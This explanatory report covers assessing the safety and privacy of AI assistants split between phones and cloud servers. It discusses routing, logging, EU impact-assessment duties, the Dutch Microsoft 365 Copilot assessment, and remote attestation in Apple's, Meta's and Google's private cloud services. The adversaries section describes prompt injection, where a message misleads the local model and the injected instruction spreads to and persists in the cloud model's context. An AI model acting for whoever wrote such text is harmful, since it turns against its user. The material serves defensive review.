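# Safety and privacy assessment of AI systems that run partly on devices and partly in the cloud

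## What a review of a split AI system has to cover

A split AI system does part of its work at the edge, on or near the user's device, and the rest in the cloud, on data-centre servers that the provider or its contractor operates. Edge hardware includes phones, laptops, cars and gateways on factory floors. *SoK*, a survey of edge AI (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), counts everything from wearable sensors to small data centres inside industrial plants as edge hardware.

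A safety assessment examines whether a split AI system may cause harm through its outputs, actions or failures. A privacy assessment examines who can learn what about people from the system's data, outputs and traffic. Both have to follow data across trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between components that different parties control. The main boundary in a split system is between the device and the cloud. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, call it "a trust boundary, not a compute split". Engineers have mostly designed it as a compute split, which divides work between a weak processor and a strong one.

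### A running example

An invented phone assistant that summarises messages can serve as an example. Its user, Ana, has forty unread messages in a chat about her shared flat. She asks for a summary, and a small model on the phone writes one. Then she asks the assistant to work out who still owes what for the repairs and to write a firm but polite note to the landlord. These tasks are harder, so the phone passes the request to a larger model in the cloud. One company, the provider, writes the app, trains both models and rents servers from a contractor. Another company makes the phone.

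| Part | Data it handles | Who controls it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Ana's request; messages from other people | Ana, and anyone who can message her | Ana |
| Local model | The request and the messages it concerns | Provider; the phone's maker may pick the version | Provider; anyone able to extract the file from a phone |
| Routing rule | The request, sometimes the local model's first attempt; signal and battery | Provider; Ana, if the app offers a switch | Provider; researchers who take the app apart |
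| Local store | Message history, earlier summaries | Ana, within what the app and operating system allow | Ana in part; anyone holding the unlocked phone |
| Network link | Encrypted traffic, with its size, timing and addresses | Network operators and any relay | Anyone on the path, for the traffic pattern only |
| Cloud gateway | Credentials, time and size of requests; in some designs the text | Provider or contractor | Their staff; auditors under contract |
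| Cloud model | The request and whatever context comes with it | Provider; the contractor owns the machines | Provider; outsiders mostly through test questions |
| Output filter (a large copy on the server, a small one on the phone) | Draft answers, often the request too | Provider | Provider; outsiders through test questions |
| Logs | Errors, timings, routing decisions; sometimes message text by mistake | Provider on the server, the app on the phone | Provider; Ana, if the app lets her export them |
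| Update channel | New models, rules and filters; the phone's type and version numbers | Provider and the phone's maker | Both companies; outsiders, if they publish releases |

Whoever controls the routing rule decides which messages leave the phone, and products differ in who that is. For the cloud service behind WhatsApp's message summaries, Meta promises in its *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* that it cannot trigger the sharing of any data without the user's action. On Android, the app's developer chooses among four inference modes, according to Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*. In *Experimental hybrid inference and new Gemini models for Android*, Ezan (2026) describes the routing behind these modes as simple and rule-based, and developers can write their own instead.

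An outsider with enough time can reverse-engineer most of what is on the phone, but can see only what the provider chooses to show of the server side. Two techniques are meant to narrow that gap. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are hardware-protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. In remote attestation, hardware produces a signed statement about the software it is running.

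### Three arrangements

An assistant can run entirely on the device. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, Gemini Nano, a small model for phones, works this way, so sensitive information stays on the device and features work offline. Google adds in its developer documentation that AICore, the Android system service that runs the model, has no direct internet access, isolates each request and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. However, models small enough for a phone still perform worse than large ones on complex tasks.

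An assistant can also run entirely in the cloud. The provider then has only one copy of the model to test, monitor and fix, and the user gets the strongest model available. But the provider can normally read the user's requests, which Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges is true of server-based AI in general.

Most interest is now in split systems, because running everything on the device or everything in the cloud doesn't suit everyone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* that the cloud exposes raw prompts, while consumer hardware often cannot run the model at all. Splitting the work can also reduce cost and latency. In a test by Yuan and colleagues on conversations with text and images, a trained router divided turns between a small local model and a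 large cloud model. This matched the quality of using the cloud throughout, with 35% lower latency and 45% lower cost.

Apple's third generation of models, a commercial example, has two models for the device and three for servers. The device models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and the larger activates 1 to 4 billion at a time. The most capable server model runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, so one assistant can use equipment from several companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software there.

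Ana's assistant hands whole requests from one model to another, but some systems split a single model between the device and the server. In Li and colleagues' design, the device does the first steps of the computation and part of the last, and the server does the computationally heavy steps in between. The device and server exchange intermediate numbers instead of the raw text, so the privacy question is how much of the text someone could recover from those numbers.

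### Faults at the join

A review has to cover how the phone and the server work together, as well as each on its own. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) separates the evaluation of components from that of the whole system. In its example, a model that recognises objects well during parking does not make a car safe, because the car also has to manoeuvre and avoid obstacles. However, the paper's taxonomy excludes the integration of AI and non-AI components, where a good deal can go wrong in Ana's assistant.

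A review should first cover routing, the choice between the local model and the cloud model. The phone must make this choice before the difficulty of the request is known, which Yuan and colleagues call "a bet on latent complexity". Switching to the cloud in mid-conversation also means sending the earlier dialogue, whole or compressed, so that the new model can follow. When Ana asks about the repairs, the phone may upload the forty messages and the summary along with her question. A test of the local model alone would show that no text leaves the phone, and a test of the cloud service alone would show a properly encrypted request. Neither test would reveal that a summary Ana thought was private had also been sent. Training the router does not reduce this risk, because in both methods that Yuan and colleagues describe, the reward weighs answer quality against cost or delay and leaves out the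 sensitivity of the text.

Fallback can go from device to cloud or from cloud to device. In Android's "prefer on-device" mode, the software tries the local model first. If that model is missing or cannot handle the request, the software logs an error on the device and automatically sends the request to the cloud. Google notes in its setup guide that a request to a missing model does not start a download. Two people with the same app and settings can therefore have different privacy if only one of their phones has finished downloading the model.

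The link to the cloud can also fail, for example when Ana's train enters a tunnel. A request that the router classified as too hard for the small model then either goes to that model anyway or goes unanswered. The large output filter runs on the server, so it becomes unavailable too. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that disconnected devices cannot rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud. They have to enforce their limits locally, and Microsoft recommends that they defer risky operations they cannot protect.

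The versions of a system's components also drift apart. AICore, not the app, determines which local model and version a phone holds, so a developer may test with one model and ship to phones that have another. Wingarz and colleagues expect consistent updates to be especially hard where different authorities share responsibility for the models, and Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, list version compatibility among the problems that grow with the number of releases. If users' phones have three versions of the local model, and there are two versions each of the cloud model and the filter, twelve combinations are in use, and a review of the newest set covers only one.

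A review also has to cover logs, on the device as well as the server. A provider can strip message text from its server logs and still leave it on the phone. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an outside security review, reported that the client could log sensitive data from the model's work, and rated the issue low severity. Logs can also record too little to show what happened. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) proposes recording each cloud call's trigger, the fields sent, the service used, the result, whether the system acted on it and whether the user confirmed. Apple gives users some of this information in a report of requests sent to its cloud, which they can export from their iPhones, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*.

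### Adversaries

"Nobody can read the messages" means little until the reviewer says who might try. For Ana's assistant there are six candidates.

- An outsider has no special access, but can watch the network link, attack the gateway or simply send Ana a message.
- An insider at the provider has an account on the servers or the build system and acts against company policy.
- The provider itself may read or keep data as a matter of policy, or because a court orders it to.
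- The device's owner can copy the local model's weights or disable the filter on the phone. The owner may also be someone other than the user, such as an employer.
- A third-party contractor runs servers, relays or public records on the provider's behalf.
- A model that its input has misled acts for whoever wrote that input. The usual route is prompt injection: text in a document, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction.

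Published threat models each cover part of this list. Meta names insiders, vendors in its supply chain and malicious users who target other users. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces sensitive values with placeholders to hide them from the cloud. It assumes an "honest-but-curious" cloud, which follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can from the data it receives. This assumption excludes a provider that quietly changes the protocol. Microsoft is more concerned with edge devices, which attackers may be able to access physically. Contractors deserve more attention than users are likely to give them. NCC Group (2025), which assessed WhatsApp's summary service for Meta, notes that several third parties play key roles in the service.

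The misled model differs from the others because it has no motives and holds valid credentials. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that prompt injection will occur. In a split system, it can also spread. Yuan and colleagues describe how an injected instruction can pass from one model to others and persist in the accumulated context long after the first attack. For example, one message in the flat chat could distort the local model's summary, which the phone would then send to the cloud model as background.

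### Safety claims and privacy claims

A review might cover the safety claim that the assistant never sends a message Ana has not approved and the privacy claim that nobody at the provider can read her messages. These claims need different evidence. A reviewer can get some evidence about the safety claim by running the assistant a thousand times, because a wrongly sent message would show up. Those runs provide almost no evidence about the privacy claim, because a copy of her messages on a server would leave no trace in the assistant's answers.

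Safety and privacy can also conflict. If someone uses the system's cloud model to write hundreds of fraudulent letters to tenants, the provider can catch this only by reading requests or having software read them and report back, which the privacy claim rules out. Meta met a milder form of the problem when it designed its service. It admits that any service of that size needs some observability, but that observability "can be at odds with the goal of confidential computing". Its compromise is a filter that lets only approved log lines, such as error logs, out of the protected environment.

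Error logs help diagnose crashes but are of little use against fraud. A provider could run a misuse filter inside the protected environment, so that software refuses bad requests without any employee reading them. But if the service keeps nothing after a session ends, as Meta promises, nobody can link a hundred fraudulent letters written in separate sessions. Deleting the data protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect, so a review should assess both and report how much monitoring the provider has given up for its privacy promise.

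### Limits on the model, and kinds of evidence

An assistant that can send the landlord's note itself is an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an application. Two techniques for limiting what an agent can reach are common in both testing and deployment.

A sandbox is a technical environment that limits the files, network and tools a program can access. It is different from a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which an authority supervises the trial of a new system.

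A capability is a program's right to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading a single chat. What a model is able to do is called its ability. Capability isolation gives each component only the capabilities its task needs and enforces this limit outside the model, so a summariser without the right to send messages cannot send any, even if it is misled.

The evidence for or against a claim comes in seven kinds:

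1. Documents, such as data-flow maps, impact assessments and the provider's own security papers.
2. Attestation, which a device can check against a transparency log, a public append-only list of released software.
3. Expert audits, in which outside specialists examine code and configuration, usually under contract to the provider.
4. Laboratory experiments, which measure, for instance, what an observer can infer from traffic, or how the local model's behaviour changes after quantization (storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine).
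5. Sandboxed tests of what a model does with tools before release, and tests of the restrictions on it afterwards.
6. Field observation of systems in ordinary use.
7. Incident reports from test environments, single devices and whole fleets.

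## Reviews on paper: data-flow maps, impact assessments and legal duties

In a document review, the reviewer checks a provider's account of its system without running it. The reviewer uses design papers, contracts, privacy notices and settings guides to work out where personal data goes and what could go wrong along the way. A document review usually comes first because it takes little effort and shows which parts of the system most need testing.

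### Drawing the map

The reviewer first maps every data flow as an arrow, noting what data it carries, why, and how long the receiver keeps the data. The map should include flows the user never sees, such as crash reports and model downloads. A product described as "local" may still send data off the device. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) defines a model as running locally if the computation happens on the device that receives the query, whether or not all the data stays there.

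Next the reviewer marks the trust boundaries. One is between Ana's phone and the cloud. Another is where messages enter the phone, because anyone who can write to the flat chat can send text to the local model.

Each part then needs a responsible party. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, who works on the controller's behalf. In the example, the provider is the controller and its server contractor is a processor. Ana is neither, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, but this exemption does not cover the company that provides her with the app. The review must also protect the data of her flatmates and landlord, although none of them installed the app.

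At each boundary, the reviewer asks what each possible adversary could do there. Each threat gets a rating for likelihood and severity, then a measure against it, then a second rating for the risk that remains. The ratings are judgements, and two competent reviewers can differ by a step, so the written reasons matter more than the colour of the cell. Three rows for Ana's assistant, with invented ratings, might look like this:

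| Flow and boundary | Responsible party | Threat | Rating | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair question, forty messages and earlier summary, from phone to cloud | Provider | The phone uploads private text that the question did not need | High | Select only messages about repairs; show Ana the selection before sending | Medium: the selection can be wrong, and the flatmates have no say |
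| Error log, from app to provider | Provider | A crash report contains message text | Medium | Remove text before writing the log; delete logs after a week | Low: an unforeseen error may still include text |
| Incoming message, from any sender to the local model and on to the cloud model | Provider | Prompt injection changes the note to the landlord | High | Give the models no right to send; Ana approves each note | Medium: Ana may approve a bad note without reading it closely |

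The second and third measures are technical claims that someone can test later. The first is partly a question of fairness, and the reviewer can't determine by testing whether Ana's consent is enough for messages that other people wrote.

### An earlier threat model, for the hardware

NCC Group's 2024 report is a much longer list of threats to AI hardware on personal and edge devices. Google commissioned it that spring, and a small team of specialists compiled it from published research. For a model running on a device, they listed three assets: the model, the user's data, and the separation between accounts on the same device. The team considered attacks by malware and spyware developers, and by ordinary users who want to disable a model's filters. These attackers could get in through the software that communicates with the AI chip, the device's storage, or physical access to the device.

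Local processing is not necessarily private. NCC Group collected six published attacks on graphics chips, which many AI systems use for their calculations. One flaw, known as LeftoverLocals, let a program already on the device read another program's data, including a user's prompts to a language model. A data-flow map that covers only data leaving the device would not show this leak, because the data moves between two programs on the same chip.

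The report also covers distributed deep learning, in which several machines each compute part of a model. Machines that handle the first or last layers can most easily reconstruct what the user typed or received. This gives some support to the design by Li and colleagues, in which the user's device keeps the first steps and part of the last. NCC Group advises against distributed deep learning where privacy and integrity are critical, unless one owner controls all the machines. The discussion is mainly about swarms of many machines with many owners, where a hostile participant has more places to hide. Taken literally, though, the advice would also rule out most splits between a phone and a provider.

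The report's main weakness is its heavy reliance on analogy. NCC Group assumed that security flaws in graphics chips would closely resemble those in other AI chips, because both communicate with the operating system in similar ways. It based its warnings about devices tied to a single AI vendor on outages and break-ins elsewhere in computing, and acknowledged that it had not yet seen these harms in AI. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it provides little information about how likely each attack is on a particular phone.

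### What EU law brings into scope

In the EU, several laws limit a provider's freedom to assess the app and the cloud service separately, or to assess only one of them.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It always requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A company that processes the private messages of millions of people would find it hard to argue that it doesn't need a DPIA, because many of those messages discuss illness, politics and religion.

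The assessment must at least describe the processing and its purposes systematically, evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to people, and set out the measures planned against those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and review the assessment when the risk changes. If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before the processing starts. These duties apply to the processing wherever it takes place. Ana's repair question is one operation that begins on her phone and ends on a server, so an assessment that covers only the server omits the processing on her phone.

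The fundamental-rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act applies more narrowly, to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, but not to critical infrastructure. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry it out when they use AI in these ways, as must anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm those groups may suffer, how people will oversee it, and what happens if harm occurs. A DPIA can supply part of this. Ana's assistant is not a listed use, but a city that used the same two models to decide who qualifies for housing benefit would probably have to carry out the assessment.

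According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, which also delays Article 27 from August 2026 to that date. The duties for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

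The Act also provides two ways to test a system under supervision. The first is the regulatory sandbox (Article 57), run by a national authority, in which a provider develops and tests a system according to a plan agreed with the authority. The provider then receives a report on its activities and results, which it can use to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The 2024 text gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running. The Omnibus also amended the sandbox rules, so this deadline may have changed, and the consolidated text gives the current one.

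Article 60 covers tests of Annex III systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The provider must have a testing plan approved by the market surveillance authority, register the test, and get informed consent from participants. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once by up to six more. For a split system, it is worth checking whether the plan includes tests without a connection, because a trial on office phones with a good connection would not show how the system behaves when it can't reach the cloud.

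The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, gives the most direct answer to the question of scope. It defines a "product with digital elements" as software or hardware together with its "remote data processing" solutions. Processing at a distance counts as remote data processing if the software was designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The provider of Ana's assistant trained the cloud model and wrote the software around it, and the app cannot answer the repair question without them. The cloud service therefore belongs in the app's own security assessment, regardless of who owns the servers. If the app instead called another company's general-purpose model, and the provider had no responsibility for that model's development, the model would probably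 fall outside the definition, though the provider would still have to take care over what it builds on.

Since 11 September 2026, this law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. It does not cover cars, because they have their own rules.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives organisations voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, what to document and when to repeat it, so it is a reasonable template when the law does not require an assessment.

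### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Its models run in the cloud, so the edge part is only the office program or browser on the user's computer. But it raises many of the same questions as Ana's assistant, because it draws on an organisation's mail, chats and files.

Public bodies can assess Microsoft 365 Copilot largely from the vendor's descriptions. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) gives them a data protection impact assessment template to adapt, based broadly on one from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In a draft assessment for a pilot with about 30 users, even the ICO (2024), Britain's data protection authority, refers readers to Microsoft's own overview of the product and its privacy.

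SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, and the Dutch Justice Ministry's office for managing large software suppliers had consultants test Microsoft Copilot as well as read the documents. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports that the consultants intercepted network traffic, including cookies, from Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser. They found 208 types of telemetry event, the small records a program sends to its maker about how people use it. They also examined Microsoft's reply to a formal request for personal data and asked Copilot questions. In one answer, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five references were to the same article in the test files.

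The first report, published in December 2024, ran to 213 pages and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. Informatiebeveiligingsdienst's *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the security service for Dutch municipalities, summarises the four. By September 2025 all of them had a lower rating:

| High risk in December 2024 | Rating in September 2025 | What had changed |
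|---|---|---|
| People could not get a complete, intelligible copy of the data about their use | Low | Better access to diagnostic data; an explanation of why some fields were empty |
| Copilot produced wrong or incomplete personal data, and users might not notice | Medium | Promised changes to the interface, not yet in place |
| Microsoft had not documented which data it collected about use | Low | Fuller public documentation |
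| Long retention could let someone re-identify people from pseudonymised data | Medium | A retention period of 18 months |

The third risk shows why it helped to combine documents with measurement. Microsoft's *Required service data* describes such data as necessary to deliver a function and keep it secure and up to date. A reviewer could not tell from this description how many kinds of record the programs send. The captured traffic provided a count and gave the assessors something specific to ask about. However, interception can only show what leaves the computer, and Informatiebeveiligingsdienst noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft kept prompts or parts of them. On paper, Microsoft could keep the data for as long as the user remained a customer plus 180 days, possibly more than ten years for a long-serving municipal employee.

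The second risk is partly about safety. Microsoft filters Copilot's answers to keep out harmful content, and has since added a second filter to stop Copilot from judging employees by their messages at work. The assessors counted the filters as a possible source of harm, because an answer about a person can mislead if a filter has silently removed part of it. According to PPC Land, Microsoft had published four sentences on the purpose of the newer filter. SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about wrong filtering as well as wrong facts.

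In December 2024 the ministry's office, SLM Rijk, concluded that public bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. Its memo on the findings, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), records that Microsoft had not yet made concrete commitments, though small, well-supervised pilots could continue. The office had also started a broader assessment of fundamental rights to gain experience with the method, but suspended it because the method did not suit a general-purpose system. Organisations preparing for Article 27 may face the same problem, because the article concerns a specific process and specific groups of people, and a general-purpose writing assistant has neither until an organisation decides what to use it for.

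In the negotiations that followed, Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, promised information about accuracy by 4 April 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium and nine low risks, and SURF dropped its general advice against using the product. As far as the public accounts show, the ratings changed mostly because of documentation, explanation and policy. Two risks stayed at medium because Privacy Company judged that some measures were not yet sufficient or could not yet verify them. The low ratings hold only if each institution takes the recommended precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, so two universities with the same licence can have different risks.

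The latest reassessment left the advice unchanged. Kimmijser (2026), who leads Microsoft's public-sector business in the Netherlands, reported on 27 May in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the risks from inaccurate output and from 18-month retention both remain medium. He added that Microsoft considers Copilot compliant on both points.

### Where the map and the system can differ

A document review cannot establish that the running system matches its description. Even careful readers of the same assessment can describe a system differently. SLM Rijk writes that Copilot relies on an organisation's existing permissions, while Informatiebeveiligingsdienst warns that Copilot can reach poorly protected documents even if the user lacks the necessary access. The warning may just be loosely worded. Further reading would not settle whether Copilot bypasses permissions, but a tester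 with two accounts and one restricted file could check in an afternoon.

Timing is another difficulty, because Article 35 requires an assessment before processing starts, when there may be little to measure. Privacy Company assessed EduGenAI, a Dutch AI service for education, while its developers were still building it. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) says that the consultants could not yet test the service's accuracy or its effect on human rights. A live system also has users and data flows that were probably absent during development, as the training chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* points out. Assessments can also go out of date quickly. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a 245-page Danish government assessment of Copilot, needed a second version less than three months after the first. A provider can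 change a routing rule overnight, which leaves the data-flow map out of date.

A reviewer can catch such changes on the phone by capturing its traffic again, as the Dutch assessors did. This does not work for changes on the server, because a copy of Ana's messages kept there would not show in her phone's traffic. A code audit can show what the provider wrote, but the reviewer still needs evidence that the servers are running that code.

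## How a device can check the cloud it sends data to

When Ana's phone opens an ordinary encrypted connection, the server's certificate shows that the server belongs to the provider, but not what it does with her forty messages after decrypting them. An engineer could have switched on extra logging, for example. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing its cloud AI service, researchers generally cannot verify a provider's promise not to log certain data, and the provider often has no lasting way to enforce it. Remote attestation lets the phone check the server's software before sending the messages, and withhold them if the check fails.

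### Why the server has to read the text

Keeping the text hidden from the server would be better, and two techniques can do this in principle. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation gives several independent companies each a disguised share of the data to calculate on, and they can read the data only if all of them, or a large enough group, collude.

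Both techniques are far too slow for AI. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's private cloud service for NCC Group by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), notes that they can handle simple tasks such as generating a digital signature. It estimates that any modern AI inference, meaning one run of a model to produce an answer, is "millions to billions of times more computationally intensive". This figure compares the size of the two tasks and is not a measured slowdown. If an encrypted signature took one second, a task a million times larger would take more than eleven days at the same rate, and one a billion times larger would take almost 32 years. The review concludes that, for the foreseeable future, servers must process plain text and users must trust whoever built the hardware.

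Providers therefore try to protect the text while the server processes it. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system and its programs. The AI chip needs similar protection because most of the model's calculations happen there.

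### The check, step by step

The check starts when the server boots. Before each piece of software runs, the previous piece computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hardware then combines this hash with the result so far:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next component))

H is the hash function. The final measurement depends on every component and the order in which they started. If an engineer replaces the log filter with one that lets message text through, the measurement changes. This exposes any change to the things the system measures, but not changes to anything else. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, the researcher Drinor Selmanaj showed in Apple's research environment that a tampered server and a clean one gave the same attestation, a flaw that Apple has since fixed.

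A server could report a false measurement, so the processor signs the real one with a private key that software cannot extract. The signed statement also contains a public key that belongs to the TEE. Ana's phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This stops an ordinary computer from posing as a TEE and anyone intercepting the connection from substituting their own key. It works only as long as the hardware's private keys stay secret, and Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the guarantees of TEEs.

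An attacker who broke into a server in May and copied its key could also keep presenting May's statement after the provider had fixed the flaw. To prevent this, the phone sends a fresh random number, which the hardware includes in the statement it signs. Some systems use expiry dates as well or instead. Google's internal tokens are valid for a limited time, so they depend partly on the servers' clocks being right. Neither method shows what the server will run after the check, so the system also has to stop new code from loading. On Apple's servers, only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine can run.

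The phone now has the measurement of the server's software, but that software may be a version nobody outside the company has seen. The phone therefore checks that the measurement appears in a transparency log, which is public and append-only. The provider can't quietly give Ana a special version of the software, because it would have to list that version in the log first. The provider can still publish bad software, but the log keeps a permanent record that it did. A log entry may be only a hash, so to find out what the software does, outsiders also need the program itself or source code that compiles to exactly the same file.

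The phone releases the key to Ana's messages only after all the earlier steps succeed. It encrypts the messages with a new session key, then encrypts that key with the public key from the server's statement. The load balancers and other machines along the way carry the messages but cannot read them. If any earlier step fails, the phone keeps the session key and the messages never leave it in readable form.

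These checks all depend on the software on the phone. Ana's provider writes her app, and she couldn't tell if it skipped the comparison with the log. A review therefore has to include the checking code, which researchers can at least extract from a phone.

### Hiding who is asking

Attestation protects the content of a request, but the provider could still see which user sent it. Hiding the user's identity also helps security, because an attacker who controls one server out of thousands can't steer a particular user's requests to it without knowing which requests are theirs.

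All three services below use a relay run by another company. In Oblivious HTTP, the protocol that Apple and Meta use, the phone sends an encrypted request to the relay, which forwards it to the provider's gateway without Ana's internet address. The relay has her address but cannot read the request, and the gateway receives only the relay's address. Google sends traffic through a similar tunnel, with relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly.

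The service still needs to check that the request comes from a genuine user, but having Ana log in would identify her and defeat the purpose of the relay. Apple and Google use blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it. In a simplified version, the phone disguises a token *m* by multiplying it by *r*^*e*, where *r* is a random number and *e* is part of the server's public key. The server signs the result with its private key *d* and returns *m*^*d* · *r* (all calculations are modulo a large number). The phone divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on the token. When the phone later presents the token, the service can verify the signature but cannot link the token to the user it was signed for.

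The relay protects Ana only if its operator and the provider do not combine their records. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google and a relay company could together match a request to a user. The companies' contract forbids this, and the reviewers think it would most likely happen through a court order. The relay also doesn't remove identifying details from the text, and Ana's forty messages probably mention her, her flatmates and the address of the flat.

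### Three deployed designs

The services differ most in who compares the server's software with the approved list. Apple devices make this check themselves, using a log that Apple keeps. WhatsApp also makes it on the user's device, but with a log that another company keeps. In Google's 2025 design, the phone relied on Google's internal systems for the check.

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute:

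1. Servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
2. Technical measures enforce the guarantees, so they do not depend on outside components such as load balancers.
3. Staff have no privileged access that could bypass the guarantees, even during an outage.
4. An attacker cannot target one user without attempting to compromise the whole system.
5. Researchers can verify the guarantees, and can verify that the servers run the software they inspected.

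Because of these requirements, the servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and fix things. Each server creates new disk encryption keys when it restarts, so nobody can read what it wrote before the restart. The phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so a single compromised server could decrypt only a small portion of requests.

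Apple promises to publish the software image for every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant updates are available. Phones can therefore send data to a release that outsiders cannot yet examine. The log records the release's exact contents, so Apple cannot later publish a different file in its place, but a fault could go unseen for weeks.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, where Apple doesn't make the hardware. The servers there use Intel processors with Intel's TEE technology, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust by independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware that the rest of the check depends on. A false statement signed with one vendor's stolen key would therefore not be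 enough to pass. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to reduce the risk of supply-chain tampering. A genuine chip in an attacker's laboratory should fail the check because it would not be in the ledger.

In addition to using the TEE in these data centres, Apple requires that all software from the firmware to the host's operating system be open to inspection and protected against privileged access. Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026). At the launch, Apple said that all the protections would be in place only gradually, over the summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel, that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved, and that Apple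 planned to update its security guide later in the year.

Google's Private AI Compute, which launched in November 2025, uses a longer chain of trust. The phone's software already contains a public key. Keystore, a Google system that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other programs, holds the matching private key. A front-end server that receives Ana's request needs Keystore to decrypt it, and Keystore does so only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The front-end server then passes the request to other servers, each of which also needs a token from Borg Prime, and finally to Google's own AI chips.

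The phone can verify that the server can use the right key, but it must rely on Google's systems to have given access only to the right software. Anderson and colleagues judge that this protects users well against a rogue employee, because no single insider should be able to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the AI chips. But Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server. The reviewers consider this power unavoidable, because Google designs and builds the chips that process the text. In the launch post, *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promises that the data is accessible to nobody but the user, "not even Google". That is fair if "Google" means employees acting on their own, but too strong if it means the company.

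Outsiders could check little of this chain in 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger with hashes of the server programs and a network log that shows Pixel users when their phone used the service. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. At the time of NCC Group's review, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check whether someone had compromised the service.

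Google's latest update to Private AI Compute could change what outsiders can verify and what the service stores. On 23 September 2026, Google announced a persistent memory for the service in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The plan, also covered in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), includes keys on users' devices, a public record of the server's software, a new audit and a check that runs on the device. If the device can compare the server's software with a record that Google cannot secretly change, the design will move closer to Apple's. The original service discards user data at the end of a session, but stored memories give an attacker something to collect over time. A reviewer would also need to know what happens to the keys when a user loses a phone.

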